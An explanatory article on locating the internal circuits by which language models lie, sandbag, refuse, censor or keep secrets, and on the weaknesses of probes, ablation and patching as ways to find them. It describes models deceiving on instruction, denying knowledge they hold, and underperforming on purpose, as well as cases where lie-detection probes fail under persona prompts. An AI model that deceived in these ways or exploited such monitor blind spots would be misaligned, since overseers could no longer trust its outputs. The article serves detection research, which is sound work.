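# Can the circuits by which a language model conceals information be reliably identified?

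## What a concealment circuit is

A concealment circuit is a small group of components inside a language model that causes the model to withhold or falsify information it holds. For example, a chatbot may refuse a question it could answer, give a false answer on instruction, or score badly on a test it could pass. Researchers look for the components that cause such behavior using mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a network's internal activity to find which computations produce its outputs. "Concealment" here means a mismatch between the information a model holds and what it outputs, and does not imply intention.

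In the simple example used from here on, a user tells a model to lie and then asks for the capital of Australia. The model answers "Melbourne", although without the instruction it would answer "Canberra". Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, studied this case in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with about eight billion parameters.

### From prompt to answer

Nearly all current chatbots are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For example, a head can copy information from the position of "Australia" to the final position. Each layer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron)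 block, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers of 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total.

Heads and MLP blocks do not overwrite the vector. They add to it, according to a formula that Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

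Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and $f_i^{l}$ is the output of its MLP block. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which all layers communicate. Whatever one component adds stays there unless a later component removes it.

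After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a learned vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a score, the logit, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Since the stream is a sum, each score is a sum too, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, split it into one term per component. If each city name is a single token, and leaving aside a rescaling step at the end, the margin by which the lie beats the truth is

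$$s_{\text{Melbourne}} - s_{\text{Canberra}} = \sum_{c} o_c \cdot (u_{\text{Melbourne}} - u_{\text{Canberra}})$$

where $o_c$ is what component $c$ added to the stream at the final position (the starting vector counts as a component) and $u$ is the learned vector for each city. This tally covers direct contributions only. A head in the middle of the network that carries the word "lie" forward to later layers may contribute nothing to the margin itself and still settle the outcome, so nobody can find a circuit just by reading off the largest terms.

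The logit lens applies the same final comparison to the stream at an earlier layer, which shows the token that scores highest at that point. At the question mark that ends the prompt, Huan and colleagues found "Canberra" on top in the late layers, with high confidence. Two positions later, among the formatting tokens before the reply, the candidates were New York, Sydney and Perth, with no clear leader. "Melbourne" ranked first at the last position. Candidate answers also appeared before the reply when the model told the truth, so they are not in themselves a sign of lying. It is more telling that Canberra, the correct answer, ranked first before the model gave a false one.

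### Circuits and their tests

Researchers represent a model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research still uses, *MechRL* (2026) counts 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, and treats this level of detail as a modelling decision. A finer graph might use neurons, the individual units inside MLP blocks. A circuit is a part of the graph, but researchers differ in how much they require of it. Rai and colleagues use the term for a subgraph responsible for a behaviour. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, require a subgraph sufficient to produce the behaviour, and warn that the 1,000 highest-scoring edges they extract from each model do not necessarily form a complete circuit.

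Circuits also vary a lot in size. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes 18 neurons and one attention head that make verbs agree with their subjects. The final circuit in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) has 189 heads.

Researchers test a circuit by ablating components, which means replacing each component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another prompt. A circuit is sufficient if the model still produces the behaviour when everything else is ablated, and necessary if ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour. In the Australian case, the model would still answer "Melbourne" with only a sufficient circuit intact, and would stop lying if a necessary circuit were ablated.

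Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, offer as one simple version

$$F(M, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s(M(x)) - s(C(x))\,\big|$$

where $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, $s$ is a score such as the Melbourne–Canberra margin, and the average runs over many prompts $x$. Lower is better on this version; other authors rescale so that 1 means a perfect match. As *Query Circuits* (2025) points out, one measure can serve both tests. High faithfulness of the circuit supports sufficiency, and low faithfulness of everything outside it supports necessity.

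*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, uses two metrics for how faithfully a circuit reproduces a model's behavior, one for how strongly the circuit performs and one for how closely it matches the full model. A circuit can score well on one and badly on the other. The 189 heads of *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* perform better alone than the intact model does, apparently because many of the omitted heads were suppressing the answer. A circuit that produced lies more consistently than the full model would likewise score high on performance and low on resemblance. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) also reports that small, reasonable-looking changes in the ablation often change faithfulness scores significantly.

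Necessity needs a control, since removing any large set of components damages a network. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare the circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

A test for a concealment circuit would measure success at lying instead of accuracy. It would also have to distinguish truth from gibberish, since a model that produces gibberish has stopped lying too. The convincing result is a true answer, such as "Canberra" for the capital of Australia. Huan and colleagues therefore graded gibberish separately from both truth and lies. In their main ablation, setting 12 of the 1,024 heads to zero reduced the rate of lying to the model's ordinary error rate. This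 is evidence that the 12 heads are necessary for lying, but it doesn't show whether they could produce a lie by themselves.

Even in harmless tasks, the set of edges sufficient for a behavior can be much larger than the set whose removal disrupts it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models distinguish living from non-living things. The circuits sufficient for the task were often large, yet ablating only the 20 top-ranked edges pushed faithfulness below 0.1 in every model. Shi and colleagues set three strict tests: the circuit must perform as well as the model, the rest of the model must keep no trace of the task, and no edge may be superfluous. Two circuits that programmers had built into models by hand passed all three. Of four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed one and two passed none. Because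 none passed all three, claims to have found a concealment circuit call for caution.

### The parts of concealment

Concealment has three parts. The model represents the information internally, something in the prompt leads it to withhold that information, and some computation then keeps the information out of the answer. In the running example, these are the trace of "Canberra", the words "tell a lie", and whatever computation shifts the final position towards "Melbourne".

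*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) shows every step of concealment in text. Worked examples in its prompt put "Paris" in a passage marked as thinking, add a reminder that the task is to lie, and give "Madrid" as the spoken answer. Normally the middle step takes place in vectors that users don't see. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for models that deliberately fail tests. (A model organism is a model that researchers have given a known flaw so they can check their methods against the truth.) On this account, the prompt determines whether the model underperforms, early layers write that decision along a single direction of the residual stream, and a later layer reads it and sets the answer.

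A model could withhold the true answer by deleting it from the residual stream, by leaving it there and outweighing it with a false one, or by keeping it from reaching the final position. Deletion doesn't seem to be the usual method. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) instructed models to avoid certain concepts and could still recover those concepts from the models' internal activity even when the models successfully avoided the words.

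Researchers have studied five main forms, which differ mostly in the trigger.

| Form | What the model holds | Trigger | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lie | A fact, such as Australia's capital | An instruction to lie | A false answer |
| Refusal | An answer it could give | A type of request that safety training covers | A statement that it will not help |
| Political censorship | Facts about a sensitive event | The topic itself | An official line, or a change of subject |
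| Sandbagging | The ability to pass a test | An instruction, or a cue from training | Wrong answers |
| Secret-keeping | A particular word or fact | An instruction or training not to reveal it | Text that avoids it, or a denial |

Concealment can be partial, as experiments on secret-keeping show. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models received a word and then wrote texts. When not asked to keep the word secret, four models revealed it in their texts almost every time (97–100% on the paper's detection measure). An instruction not to reveal it lowered leakage by 20 to 27 percentage points in three of the models tested. Claude Opus scored 78% with or without the instruction. If a model still reveals much of the secret, a circuit that explains the withholding explains only part of what the model does with the word.

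### Ignorance, error and ordinary suppression

A model that never learned the capital of Australia is not concealing it when it fails to name it. Test scores can sometimes distinguish concealment from ignorance. On questions with four options, a model without the knowledge scores about 25%, and only a model that has the answer can score reliably lower. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this reasoning from clinical neuropsychology, where practitioners have used it for decades to detect feigned impairment. However, a score near chance does not prove ignorance. In the paper's experiments, small models told to underperform drifted towards particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct options.

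Error is harder to tell apart from a lie, because the output may be the same word. A model could say "Sydney" to an honest question simply because many texts mention Sydney. Huan and colleagues separate the cases by comparing two probabilities over the same questions:

$$P(\text{hallucination}) = 1 - P(\text{truth}), \qquad P(\text{lying}) = 1 - P(\text{truth} \mid \text{lying intent})$$

Lying intent means that the prompt gives the model an instruction or a reason to deceive. On its own, the formula for lying also counts questions whose answers the model doesn't know. The search over heads therefore used questions on which the model erred less than 10% of the time when honest and lied more than 90% of the time when told to.

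Ordinary suppression is the most likely source of a false discovery, since it happens inside the network all the time. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit of 26 heads includes several that write "Mary" into the stream and a few that lower its score. Wang and colleagues guess that the opposing heads hedge the prediction to limit the penalty for confident mistakes. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also treats them as calibrating confidence. The model still outputs "Mary", so nothing is hidden. A head that lowers the score of "Canberra" could be doing the same thing. It is part of a concealment circuit only if it helps keep "Canberra" out of the answer when the instruction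 to lie is present.

### Finding a circuit and saying what it is for

Identifying a circuit reliably means finding much the same components when the details of the search change. Suppose one team names 12 heads as the source of the lie about Australia, and a second team repeats the search with other questions, another wording of the instruction or another method of scoring components. If the second team finds a different set of 12, the original list may reflect the search procedure more than the model.

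A repeatable search can find a circuit that doesn't correspond to one behaviour. Every team might recover the same attention heads, but those heads might be needed for any short factual answer, true or false, in which case the label "lying circuit" would be wrong.

In the convenient case, a single circuit produces all of the model's lies and does nothing else. An engineer could remove it without affecting refusals or storytelling, and an auditor could treat its inactivity as a sign that the model is not lying.

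The relation may instead be many-to-one, with several circuits able to produce the same lie. Wang and colleagues found a mild form of this redundancy in GPT-2 small, where backup heads copied the name after the researchers disabled the regular heads. An auditor who monitors only one circuit would then miss a lie produced by another, and if an engineer removes that circuit, the model may still answer "Melbourne".

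One circuit may also serve several behaviours. Li and Subramani report that circuits for ordinary tasks share many components, at least when the components are whole heads and MLP blocks. An auditor could not tell from activity in a shared circuit whether the model was lying or writing fiction, and removing the circuit could damage both behaviours. The two complications could also occur together. For example, the lie about Canberra might have two routes to the output, each of which the model also uses to invent a city for a story.

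## Showing that the model has the information and withholds it

Anyone looking for a concealment circuit must first show that the model has the information it appears to withhold. Otherwise, they may find a circuit for guessing. The evidence can come from the model's honest answers to the same question, training that planted a secret, written reasoning that includes information missing from the answer, or the model's internal activity.

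### Asking without the trigger

The simplest check is to ask the same question without the instruction to lie. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues used this check in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a study of models that play roles such as flat-earthers. They first sampled five answers to each yes-or-no question under a neutral system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) and discarded questions on which those answers disagreed with the facts. A model that guessed independently each time would still get all five right on about one question in 32, so a long list can include a few questions that the model lacks the information to answer.

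In political censorship, the topic itself triggers the concealment, so every version of the question contains the trigger. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. The models usually gave false or evasive answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answered correctly. Ten answers per question from the smaller model yielded 26% of the reference facts. After the researchers trained it on general examples of honesty, its answers yielded 73%. The training examples did not cover the sensitive topics, so the additional facts must already have been in the model.

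Changing the language of the questions can also show that a model is withholding information it has. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), the Chinese model GLM-Z1-9B answered all 32 politically sensitive questions accurately in English but refused to answer questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong asked in Chinese.

An honest answer shows that a model can retrieve a fact in one context, but not that it retrieves the fact when it answers falsely in another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a false statement as a lie only if the model holds the contrary belief at that moment, and they warn that role-play might change the belief. Von Klinski and colleagues instead count any statement that contradicts the model's neutral answer. The definition affects a circuit search because, when a model plays a flat-earther, the components that produce its answer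 may only look up what flat-earthers say, without concealing anything.

### Secrets planted in training

Researchers know a model organism's secret because they put it there, but the model itself may not know it. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence by reflex without believing otherwise. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

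They then trained 13 model organisms from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering. One organism treats every user as a woman. When a user asked for a French translation of some sentences about a trip to the bakery, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender, although it had written in its reasoning that the user was a woman and that it needed to deny knowing this. The translation is valuable evidence because training a model to deny a fact would not by itself produce feminine endings.

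Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in this method. Verifying a hidden belief already requires detecting a lie, so a collection of verified model organisms contains only lies that show up somewhere, in this case in the written reasoning. Casademunt and colleagues add that planted behavior may be unusually localized. A circuit that is easy to find in a model organism may therefore have no equally compact counterpart in an ordinary model.

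### Reasoning that contains more than the answer

Written reasoning can also expose concealment that nobody planted on purpose. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in February and March 2025. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, an organization that archives censored material, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each. For comparison they added 20 topics unrelated to China. Their relevance score compares the words of the topic in the answer with those in the reasoning:

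$$\text{relevance} = \frac{\text{number of topic words in the answer}}{\text{number of topic words in the reasoning}} \times 100$$

DeepSeek's service returned an error or an empty reply for 12 topics. For another 72 (11.1%), the score was zero, meaning that the reasoning contained words from the topic and the answer contained none. This happened most often with legal institutions, politics and historical events. It never happened with the 20 comparison topics, but a sample that small would show no cases about one time in ten even if the true rate were 11%. Scores overall were also significantly lower for the sensitive topics, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

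A topic word in the reasoning is weak evidence that the model knows about the topic, however, because the user has just supplied the word. A model that knew nothing about a protest could repeat its name while working out what to say. Qiu and colleagues tried to recover the missing content by giving R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and comparing the two models' answers. V3's answers often included words such as "transparency" and "fact" that were absent from R1's. Two models would word an answer differently in any case, so the comparison can't show that R1 withheld each of those words.

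The study also leaves open where the suppression happened. Qiu and colleagues reached the model through DeepSeek's service, which blocked four prompts and may have filtered other answers after the model wrote them. If it did, no circuit inside the model would account for the gap. Running the published weights locally rules out filtering by the service, and a circuit search requires the weights anyway.

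### What a probe can read

Most models that researchers search for circuits don't write out such reasoning, and those that do may leave the secret out. A probe looks for the information in internal activity instead. It is a simple classifier, usually of the form

$$f(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is a vector from some layer of the model, $w$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1.

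Information that a probe can read may go unspoken without any concealment. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define how well a model knows the answer to a question $q$ as the share of answer pairs that a scoring method ranks correctly:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

Each pair in $\Omega$ consists of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect one $\tilde a$, and $S$ is the score. The study compared probe scores with scores based on output probabilities in three models, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The probes ranked answers better in every model, by 40% on average. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. These models had been given no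 reason to hide anything, so a gap between internal activity and output is evidence of concealment only if it depends on a trigger.

Ramnauth and Scassellati used such a trigger, an instruction not to mention something. The "white bear" in their title refers to a psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear may think of it more. They trained probes for 17 concepts on the activity of Llama-3.1-8B, using examples that evoked a concept and similar ones that omitted it. On these labelled examples, the probes reached an average AUC of 0.86, meaning that a randomly chosen example with the concept outscored one without it 86% of the time. The evidence about suppression comes from the probes' scores on prompts with different instructions, after the researchers excluded cases in which the model used the forbidden word.

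| Example of the instruction added to "Describe an arctic environment" | Average score, all concepts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.160 |
| Include white bear in the description | 0.761 |
| Do not mention white bear | 0.792 |
| Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions | 0.664 |

These scores come from layer 1, with the activity averaged over every position in the text. The average includes the words "white bear", so a probe could score highly just by detecting those words in the prompt. This clearly explains some of the effect. When Ramnauth and Scassellati looked only at positions associated with the concept, the probes already scored 0.802 at layer 0, before any attention head had run, whether the prompt requested or prohibited the concept.

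The last instruction in the table describes the animal instead of naming it, to control for the effect of the name. Scores remained far above the baseline, and the result held in models from two other developers. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since "large white mammal" is close in meaning to "white bear" and its words are also in the averaged text. Readings from the last position alone are more persuasive, because attention heads must have carried the information there. At layer 3, the average score was 0.667 with the prohibition and 0.389 without any instruction. The difference shrank in deeper layers, but it persisted when the model was asked to mention the concept. That pattern might come from a circuit that keeps a forbidden word out of the answer, or from a model that has simply shifted to representing other content.

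The evidence that the concept leaked into the text is weaker. Descriptions written under a prohibition were slightly more similar in meaning to the forbidden concept than descriptions written without one (0.285 against 0.273), but prohibiting something unrelated, such as flowers, gave an even higher similarity of 0.297. Several attention heads attended more to the concept's words when the prompt prohibited the concept than when it requested it, with the largest difference in head 4 of layer 14. Ramnauth and Scassellati do not claim that these heads carry out the suppression, and they leave the causal role of the persisting information open.

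### Probes that succeed too easily

A high probe score may also mean very little when there are few examples. Frank trained probes to separate 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 matched controls in nine models, and the probes reached 100% accuracy in all nine at every layer he examined. In Qwen3-8B, the same kind of probe also perfectly separated prompts about food from prompts about technology. When he shuffled the labels, accuracy was still 100% from layer 3 onwards.

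Fitting a linear probe means finding a vector $w$ that satisfies $Xw = y$, where the rows of $X$ are the 48 activation vectors and $y$ holds the labels. In Qwen3-8B each vector has 4,096 entries, so there are 48 equations and 4,096 unknowns, and practically any assignment of labels has a solution. Distinguishing a real pattern from this kind of fit requires testing the probe on prompts that were not used to train it. On such prompts, probes trained on shuffled labels fell to about 50%, while those trained on true labels scored 73–100% across eight models.

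Frank then trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, holding out each topic in turn. Each model's best layer scored between 93.8% and 100%, but he chose those layers after seeing the results, and some test sets contained only two prompts. Over a fixed band of middle and late layers, accuracy fell to 78.8% in GLM-4-9B and 83.3% in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, though it stayed close to the best layer's accuracy in most of the other models. The models seem to represent political sensitivity in general, beyond the vocabulary of particular topics.

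That representation is almost useless for predicting whether the model will conceal anything. Political sensitivity was readable in all three models tested, but when asked sensitive questions in Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda in 94% of its responses, GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88%, and Phi-4-mini evaded the question in 59%. The probe reads a property of the question that may trigger concealment, rather than the withheld fact or the decision to withhold it.

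Frank also compared how the models represent political sensitivity and harmful requests. For each, he computed a direction, which is the difference between the model's average activity on two sets of prompts. He then took the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In four of five models the cosine was near zero. In the fifth, GLM-4-9B, it reached 0.93 in an early layer but fell to 0.16 with a broader set of political prompts. The cosine also depended on the number of prompts. In Yi-1.5-9B, it was 0.83 when he used eight pairs of prompts for the harmful-requests direction and 0.06 when he used 120.

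Political censorship and safety refusal may therefore have different triggers inside a model, and a researcher who mixes the two kinds of prompt may get a blended direction that describes neither. But perpendicular directions do not imply separate circuits, because one attention head can write along both.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even a probe that generalizes well may read information that plays no part in the answer. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) demonstrated this for grammatical properties, some of which were easy to read from a language model but had little influence on its predictions. The method removes the information and observes what changes. For a unit vector $v$ along the direction the probe uses, the modified activity is

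$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

with $\alpha = 1$. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the full test in four steps. The information must be readable, removing it must impair the behavior, removing a random direction must do less damage, and putting the information back must restore performance.

Suppose a model answers "Melbourne" when asked for Australia's capital, while a probe detects "Canberra" in its internal activity. If the model uses the true answer to decide what to avoid, removing that answer from its activity should make it occasionally say "Canberra" by accident. If the lie comes from a habit of naming the second-largest city, the removal should change nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts this test with activation patching, in which researchers copy activity from one run of the model into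 another. Removal tests whether the information is necessary for the behavior, and patching tests whether it is sufficient.

Frank used the removal formula on the direction for political sensitivity. Refusals disappeared in every model he tested, whereas removing directions for sentiment, formality or random noise changed refusal rates by at most 8.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that the political sensitivity direction affects refusal. He also claims that three of four models then answer accurately, but this has less support. Across those models combined, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32 and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4.

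The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, began to confuse events, for example by describing Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. Frank concludes that its factual knowledge is entangled with its censorship. But in this experiment he used values of $\alpha$ from 2 to 20. Since $h' \cdot v = (1-\alpha)(h \cdot v)$, a value of 1 would remove the political component, while a value of 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large. Such a large change could itself have caused some of the confusion, so the result is weak evidence about where the model stores its facts.

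### Matching the contrast pair

To find the components that withhold an answer, researchers usually compare the model's activity on a contrast pair, two prompts chosen so that only one triggers the concealment. Any other difference between the prompts can also change the activity, and can make components unrelated to concealment look responsible for it.

| Prompt that triggers the lie | Comparison prompt | What the search may find |
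|---|---|---|
| Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia? | Suggest a recipe for soup. | Components for geography |
| You are a ruthless swindler. What is the capital of Australia? | You are a kind librarian. What is the capital of Australia? | Components for tone or character |
| Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia? | Tell the truth. What is the capital of Australia? | Components for the instruction, the lie or the word "Melbourne" |

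The third pair is the best of these. Its prompts ask the same question in the same number of words, and a correct answer to the second confirms that the model knows the capital. Any difference between them still has several possible explanations, which a further prompt, "Name a large Australian city that is not the capital", can narrow down. Here too the model must avoid "Canberra" and may answer "Melbourne", but the answer is true. Components that behave the same way for this prompt as for the lie probably help to choose another city and are not specific to lying.

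Von Klinski and colleagues tested how poor matching affected the scores of lie-detection probes from earlier work. They gave three models 15 personas with false beliefs and collected 8,916 responses. In the first test, true answers followed a neutral system prompt and false ones followed a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the earlier probes scored an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94. When both answers followed the same persona prompt, a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and the one from *Did you lie?* fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Chance is 0.5, so both probes now tended to rank false answers above true ones.

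Another test checked whether the probes detected true answers or answers that followed instructions. The prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to compare "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the right ones. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4. Most of them had apparently learned to recognize whether an answer follows instructions, which usually coincides with honesty in a well-behaved chatbot.

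Matching one feature can leave another uncontrolled. Casademunt and colleagues trained a probe on identical true sentences that followed instructions to be either accurate or inaccurate. The probe can't learn the label from the answers, but it can learn it from the instructions, and the model states the truth in both cases. The opposite design keeps the instructions fixed and varies the answer. When a probe was trained this way on a large set of dialogues, its score hardly changed under the shared persona prompt (0.906 to 0.901), but it scored only 0.032 on the bracket test.

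A better set of pairs includes both true and false answers, each with and without obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions on which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, and labelled the responses by whether they were true. The resulting probe scored 0.976 under the shared persona prompt. It also scored perfectly on the bracket test, but they had designed its training data with that problem in mind. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also varies the wording, with 34 framings of the honest–dishonest contrast, and includes seven control pairs for non-deceptive behaviors.

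No list of controls is certain to be complete. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, the probe from *Did you lie?* passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for misleading features almost perfectly, then scored 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. The probe was evidently tracking something that none of the three tests had isolated. Using the same pairs to search for components could lead to the same error.

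## Locating the components: forbidden answers and instructed lies

With a well-matched contrast pair, a researcher can start looking for the components that turn "Canberra" into "Melbourne". Some search methods only read the model's activity, while others change it and observe the answer. Each can miss components that matter, so the circuit a researcher finds always depends partly on the method.

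### Reading the activity

The logit lens, which revealed "Canberra" at the question mark, shows where a candidate answer appears, but not which component wrote it or whether later components use it. It can also miss an answer, because the model compares the stream with its vocabulary only after the last layer, and an earlier layer may represent "Canberra" in a form the lens doesn't detect.

Direct logit attribution ranks components by how much each contributes directly to the final margin, so it misses heads that only pass the instruction to later layers.

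Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked the heads involved in instructed lying in seven models with a variant of this method. It measures how much a head's output changes between the two kinds of prompt:

$$w_{l,h} = \big\| W_O^{l,h}\,(\bar v_{l,h}^{+} - \bar v_{l,h}^{-}) \big\|$$

The two $\bar v$ terms are the head's average outputs on lying and honest prompts, and the matrix $W_O$ converts each output into what the head adds to the residual stream. The score can detect a head that has no direct effect on the margin. But it measures only the size of the change, so a head that responds to the word "lie" may score as high as one that helps produce the lie.

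### Removing a component

Ablation tests whether a component has an effect, but the result depends on what replaces the component's output. Suppose a head adds 5 points to the Melbourne–Canberra margin when the model lies and 4 points when it is honest. Setting its output to zero lowers the lying margin by 5 points, which makes the head look crucial, although it adds 4 of those points even when the model is honest. Replacing its output with the average over an equal mix of both prompts lowers the lying margin by only half a point.

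Zero may also be a value the component never normally produces. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, cite earlier advice against zero ablation because such a value can break a model even when the component is unimportant. They consider averages a reasonable alternative in practice. Neither method reveals a component that has a backup, because the answer may stay the same when only one of the two is missing.

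### Copying activity between runs

Activation patching uses the contrast pair directly. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. The clean run uses the prompt that produces the behavior under study, which in this case is "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" The corrupted run uses "Tell the truth" instead. In the patched run, the model receives the honest prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's output with its output from the clean run. If $m$ is the margin of "Melbourne" over "Canberra", the normalized effect is

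$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

An effect of 1 means the component alone restores the whole lying margin, and 0 means it changes nothing. The following numbers are invented. The last column applies the same formula to the probability of "Melbourne", assuming the model can only choose between the two cities.

| Run | Margin | Effect on the margin | Effect on the probability |
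|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (told to lie) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted (told to tell the truth) | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched with head A | −1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Patched with head B | −3 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

For head A, the calculation is (−1 + 5) / (3 + 5) = 0.5. The model still answers "Canberra" because the margin is still negative, but head A has closed half the gap. Head B closes a quarter of it and hardly affects the probability, so a researcher who measured only probabilities would probably discard it.

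Zhang and Nanda found such differences when they searched GPT-2 small for the heads that complete the sentence about Mary and John. They corrupted the prompt by swapping one name for the other. They found both heads known to oppose the correct name when they measured the logit difference (the margin), but only one when they measured the probability. With either measure, they found at most one of the three main heads that copy the name. The results also changed when they corrupted the prompt with random noise instead of another name. They recommend swapping words, since noise can put a model into a state that no ordinary prompt produces.

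The direction of copying also matters, because a search in only one direction can miss every head in a circuit. If two heads can each produce the lie independently, copying either one's activity from the lying run into the honest run produces it. Copying honest activity into one of them during the lying run changes nothing, because the other still produces the lie. The results are reversed if the lie requires both heads at once.

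Patching a whole head also changes everything downstream of it. Researchers use path patching to test whether head A works through head B. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes path patching as an intervention restricted to one path through the model.

### Estimating thousands of patches

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. That is feasible for a thousand heads, but GPT-2 small alone has 32,491 edges between components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all their effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients. Hanna and colleagues give the score for an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

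$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(x)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $L$ is a loss, such as the margin multiplied by −1. The gradient $\nabla_v L(x)$ measures how quickly the loss changes with the input to $v$ on the clean prompt. EAP multiplies this rate by the difference in activity, as if the loss changed along a straight line.

The estimates often don't match the effects measured by actual patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two and found a fairly weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$). On average, the estimated effects were about twice the real ones.

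EAP can also miss an important edge completely. *Beyond Patching* (2026) attributes this to saturation: where the loss is locally flat, the gradient is close to zero even if a larger change in activity would alter the answer. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

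Here $x$ and $x'$ are the vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. As a simplified example, suppose a head's activity is 3 on the lying prompt and 0 on the honest one, and the margin rises one point as the activity goes from 0 to 1 but is flat beyond that. Patching would change the margin by 1. EAP uses only the slope at 3, which is zero, so it estimates no effect. With $m = 5$, EAP-IG averages the slopes at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first point and zero at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated effect is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Hanna and colleagues also used five steps in their experiments.

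Hanna and colleagues turned the scores into a circuit by adding edges greedily, which they found gave more faithful circuits than taking the edges with the highest scores. They ranked edges by the absolute value of their scores so that the circuit would include components that lower the model's performance. To compare tasks, they divided the circuit's gain over the corrupted run by the full model's gain, as in the patching formula, and aimed for circuits that recovered at least 85% of performance with 1–2% of the edges. EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits, although both kinds overlapped strongly with circuits that researchers had found by hand.

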